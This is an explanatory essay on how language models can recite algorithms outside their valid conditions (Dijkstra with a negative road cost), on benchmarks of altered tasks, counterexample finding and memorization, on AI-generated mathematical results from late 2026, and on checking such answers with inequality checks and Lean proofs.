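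Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed. In these projects the file was always the outdated source. If a team instead writes a new convention into the file before converting its code, the same sentence would make the agent keep writing code in the old style. The agent would still report the disagreement, as both agents did in all 160 runs with the sentence, and the team could then correct whichever source was wrong.

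## Consequences for algorithm work

A program can call the right functions in the right version of a library and still use the wrong algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure for solving every problem of a certain type, and it works only under certain conditions, such as when no distance is negative. A model can recall the steps from its weights and keep the names and numbers consistent with the prompt, but neither guarantees that the steps give the right answer under the problem's conditions. The model also needs a derivation, which is an argument that they do.

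### A familiar algorithm outside its conditions

Suppose a user describes three one-way roads. Driving from A to B costs 2, from A to C costs 3, and from C to B costs −2, because the driver is paid to take that road. The user asks for the lowest cost of getting from A to B. A current model may well answer correctly.

The best-known method for such problems is Dijkstra's algorithm. It keeps a provisional distance for each place and repeatedly settles the place with the smallest one. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, describe it as settling places in order of distance. On the three roads, a standard version that never reopens a settled place does the following:

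1. It settles A at 0 and notes provisional distances of 2 for B and 3 for C.
2. It settles B at 2, the smaller of the two.
3. It settles C at 3. The road from C would now give B a distance of 3 − 2 = 1, but B is already settled.

The algorithm returns 2 for B, while the true distance is 1.

A model that recalls the algorithm can also recall its usual justification. When the algorithm settles B, any other route to B has to pass through an unsettled place that is at least as far away, and the rest of that route can only add to the distance. The last step assumes that no road has a negative length. When that assumption fails, the explanation is wrong, but it still reads well and is consistent with both the code and the answer of 2.

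Adding 2 to every weight, a familiar repair, also fails. It removes the negative number and gives weights of 4, 5 and 0, but it adds 2 to the direct road and 4 to the route through C, which uses two roads. The direct road now totals 4 and the route through C totals 5, so Dijkstra's algorithm still picks the direct road.

The same repair is harmless in a closely related problem, the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of two-way roads that connects all the places with the lowest total weight. Every spanning tree on three places has exactly two roads, so adding 2 to each road's weight raises every total by 4 and doesn't change which tree has the lowest. A model trained on text about both problems has to apply the argument that fits the problem it is given.

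The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which goes over all the roads repeatedly, gives the right answer of 1. But it works only when no loop has a negative total cost. If there were also a road from B to C that cost 1, a driver could circle between B and C and save 1 each time, so no lowest cost would exist. Gholami and Hajiaghayi's new algorithm is faster than Dijkstra's on sparse graphs, with an expected running time of O(m + n log log log n) for n places and m roads. But it requires two-way roads and no negative costs, so a model that recited it here would also be using it outside its conditions.

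### Altered tasks

Changing a familiar task slightly can show whether a model is reciting a solution. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models altered tasks, such as adding numbers in base 9 or working with a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In base 9, 5 + 6 is written 12, for one nine and two ones, and a model that recites ordinary addition writes 11. The models often did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the usual ones.

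In the same year, Miceli-Barone and colleagues created a context-memory conflict over the meaning of a word by starting short programs with a line that swapped two of Python's built-in names, such as `len` and `print`. The models mostly continued the program as if the line weren't there, and some of the larger ones were more confident in the wrong code.

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, applied the idea to whole programming problems. They built their test, CTF-Code, in four steps:

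1. They took easy problems from programming competitions. OpenAI's o1-mini solved about 96% of them.
2. Language models rewrote each problem, and the researchers kept only rewrites that changed the wording very little.
3. Experienced competitive programmers discarded rewrites that were unsolvable or had the same solution as before. They also judged whether the difficulty had changed, and wrote solutions for the rest.
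4. The researchers ran these solutions on the original test inputs to get the new correct outputs.

A model can pass an altered task by reciting an idea from the original. In one of the 186 resulting pairs, the wording changes from adding one to a number to doubling it. If the goal is to maximize the product of 2, 3 and 4, adding one works best on the smallest number (3 × 3 × 4 = 36), but doubling any of them gives 48. A program that keeps the old rule and doubles the smallest number would therefore pass every test, although there is no longer a reason to choose the smallest.

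Most of the models did worse on the changed problems, often by more than 15%. The drop was smaller for the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than on the originals. A drop alone could mean that the rewrites were harder, since the originals were problems that models already solved. But the most common error was to solve the original problem as if nothing had changed, possibly because that problem or a similar one was in the training data.

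Luo and colleagues also tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on pairs of similar problems. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 60.8% on the changed problems and 79.5% on the originals after this training, compared with 59.9% and 76.3% for the same model trained without the pairs. The gap therefore grew from 16.4 to 18.7 points. The training seems to have made the model better at programming overall, but not more sensitive to details.

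### Finding a counterexample

The three roads are a counterexample to the claim that Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest distances whatever the costs. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested whether models can produce such inputs themselves. Their benchmark, REFUTE, gives a model a problem and a wrong program that somebody submitted to the competition site Codeforces. The model has to write a script that prints an input x for which

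A(x) ≠ A*(x)

where A is the wrong program, A* is a correct one, and x obeys the rules of the problem. A computer can check this by running both programs.

To find subtle mistakes, the researchers gave priority to programs that had passed all the official tests until another contestant found an input that broke them. They removed any program that random inputs could break within a minute. The remaining 324 programs had passed a median of 17 tests. The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of the benchmark.

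| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Counterexample found | Found when also given a correct program | Found when able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that checking a solution can be harder for a model than finding one. The gap between solving and checking was large only for the two models that think before they answer, so learning to solve problems had not made them equally good at finding other people's mistakes. Giving a model a correct program barely helped it find those mistakes, even though it no longer had to solve the problem itself.

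The comparison isn't quite even, because the solving rates are estimates from each model's competition rating. They also cover the problems as a whole, while the counterexamples had to break programs chosen for being hard to break. A good human programmer might also solve half the problems and still miss most of these bugs. But the result matters for anyone who relies on a model to review its own algorithm, because the mistakes left in a plausible solution tend to be subtle.

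### Remembering the benchmark

A high score on an unaltered test can partly reflect memory of the test. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) examined this for SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports from public Python projects, by giving models only the text of a report and asking which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time. On projects outside the benchmark, the best rate was 53%.

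The 53% shows that bug reports often reveal the file, or that models know the layout of many public projects. Only the remaining 23 points suggest something specific to SWE-bench, and even those may reflect other differences between the projects. In a separate test, models reproduced up to 35% of the original code in short exact runs on SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks, which also suggests something specific to SWE-bench.

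REFUTE is better protected from memorization because Codeforces doesn't publish the inputs that broke difficult submissions. CTF-Code makes use of memorization, since an answer recited from a memorized original is easy to recognize.

All these experiments used models from mid-2025 or earlier. The types of error they found are still worth looking for, but the percentages are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

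### Three results from November 2026

**Minimum spanning trees.** Computer scientists had long wanted a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, that runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of edges, m. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, two algorithms had come close. A 1995 algorithm by Karger, Klein and Tarjan runs in linear time but uses randomness. Chazelle's deterministic algorithm takes O(m·α(m, n)) steps, where α is a very slowly growing function that stays below 5 for any realistic input.

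On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, removed the extra factor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal human intellectual intervention. The researchers then carefully verified the proof, and simplified and clarified it. Gholami and Hajiaghayi already cite the result as a building block for their work on minimum cuts.

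**The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A square has 4 facets in 2 dimensions and a diameter of 2, and a cube has 6 facets in 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but the diameter of his polytope was only about 5% above that limit. It remained open whether some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter.

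OpenAI published a disproof on 24 November. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the question mattered because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems. The method traditionally moves along the edges of a polytope, so it can be fast in every case only if short routes along them always exist. Huiberts expects little practical effect, since real programs don't follow this simple model. The number of dimensions of the smallest polytope in the construction is 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros.

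**Linear programming.** The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear limits, such as hours and materials. Earlier algorithms were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. Writing a price as 3.000001 instead of 3 could add steps. OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the number of operations grows at most polynomially with the numbers of variables and limits, however many digits the data contain. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture implies that such an algorithm can't work by walking along edges from an arbitrary starting corner.

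### Why a model could not look these answers up

A model can recall a proof only if some form of it was in the training text. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026) still described the polynomial Hirsch conjecture as the central open problem in its area. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), the mathematician Gil Kalai recalls running an open online project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. A model couldn't have recalled a consensus among experts either, because according to Huiberts, some expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most wouldn't bet either way.

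Copying from the context doesn't explain the results any better, unless someone put the main idea in the prompt. The researchers' statement largely rules that out for the spanning tree algorithm. Less is known about the Hirsch proof. Faisal notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered the work.

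This argument applies only to finished answers. The models must have drawn on many stored definitions, theorems and techniques, and had to keep long chains of their own reasoning consistent. It is hard to say how much of a new proof consists of known pieces in a new order, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The spanning tree problem shows how a model could have recalled an answer without being able to justify it. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any algorithm that compares edge costs, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast that was. A linear-time algorithm of this type now exists, so theirs must run in linear time too. A model could therefore have recited a linear-time algorithm years ago, but nobody could have confirmed that it ran in linear time, because the literature lacked the derivation.

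### What an outside check adds

When a model rereads its answer about the three roads, it may accept the answer for the same reason it gave that answer in the first place. Its earlier text also makes supporting statements more likely, as in the snowballing experiments. Agreement among several attempts doesn't show that the answer is correct either, since the model may recite the same method each time. A better check gives a result that doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

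Shortest distances have a simple check of this kind. Let d(X) be the claimed distance from A to X, with d(A) = 0. For every road from X to Y, the distances must satisfy

d(Y) ≤ d(X) + cost of the road from X to Y

because a driver can always reach Y through X. The answer of 2 for B fails on the road from C, since 2 is more than 3 − 2 = 1. With 1 for B, the three roads give 1 ≤ 2, 3 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ 1, which are all true. Adding up these inequalities along any route from A to B shows that the route costs at least d(B), so no route can cost less than 1. The route through C costs exactly 1, which completes the proof. Three comparisons are enough, and a fluent explanation of the wrong answer has no effect on them.

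This check covers only one set of roads. Running more tests covers more, but tests without negative costs would never reveal the mistake. Even tests chosen by experts can easily miss mistakes, as shown by the faulty programs in REFUTE that passed every official test. Establishing that an algorithm works on every input requires a proof, which a person or a program then has to check.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Researchers used such tools on this problem before models could write the proofs. In *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) verified a counterexample to Hirsch's original conjecture in the proof assistant Coq. They wrote an algorithm that calculates a polytope's corners, edges and diameter, proved the algorithm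 correct, and ran it inside Coq. Nobody could list the corners of OpenAI's polytopes, so the new disproof has to use a general argument. The disproof comes with a Lean certificate, and Huiberts accepted the result on that basis without reading the proof.

The quality of the writing does not affect the checker's result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a large collection of new results that the company released in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, called the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without help from AI. Lean nevertheless certified the proof. In the three-roads example, by contrast,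 a clear explanation supports the false answer of 2.

Such checks matter because even a very strong model fails often. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372 (about 9%), some of them only partial solutions. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

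Programmers can use the same tools on ordinary code. In *Return to Moravia* (2026), a Brown University course assignment, students take their own program for Kruskal's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, and have Claude translate it into Lean. They then prove that the program always finishes and has certain properties. The instructions ask Claude to keep the translation recognizably close to the student's code, because a proof about the translation is useful only if the student can tell that both programs do the same thing.

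The theorem Lean checks must also be the one the user needs. Leech and colleagues point out that somebody must compare each formal statement with the original problem, and nobody had confirmed those matches when they wrote, four days after the release. For the three roads, Lean would accept a correct proof that Dijkstra's algorithm finds all shortest distances when no weight is negative, but the user would still have to notice that one of the roads has a weight of −2.
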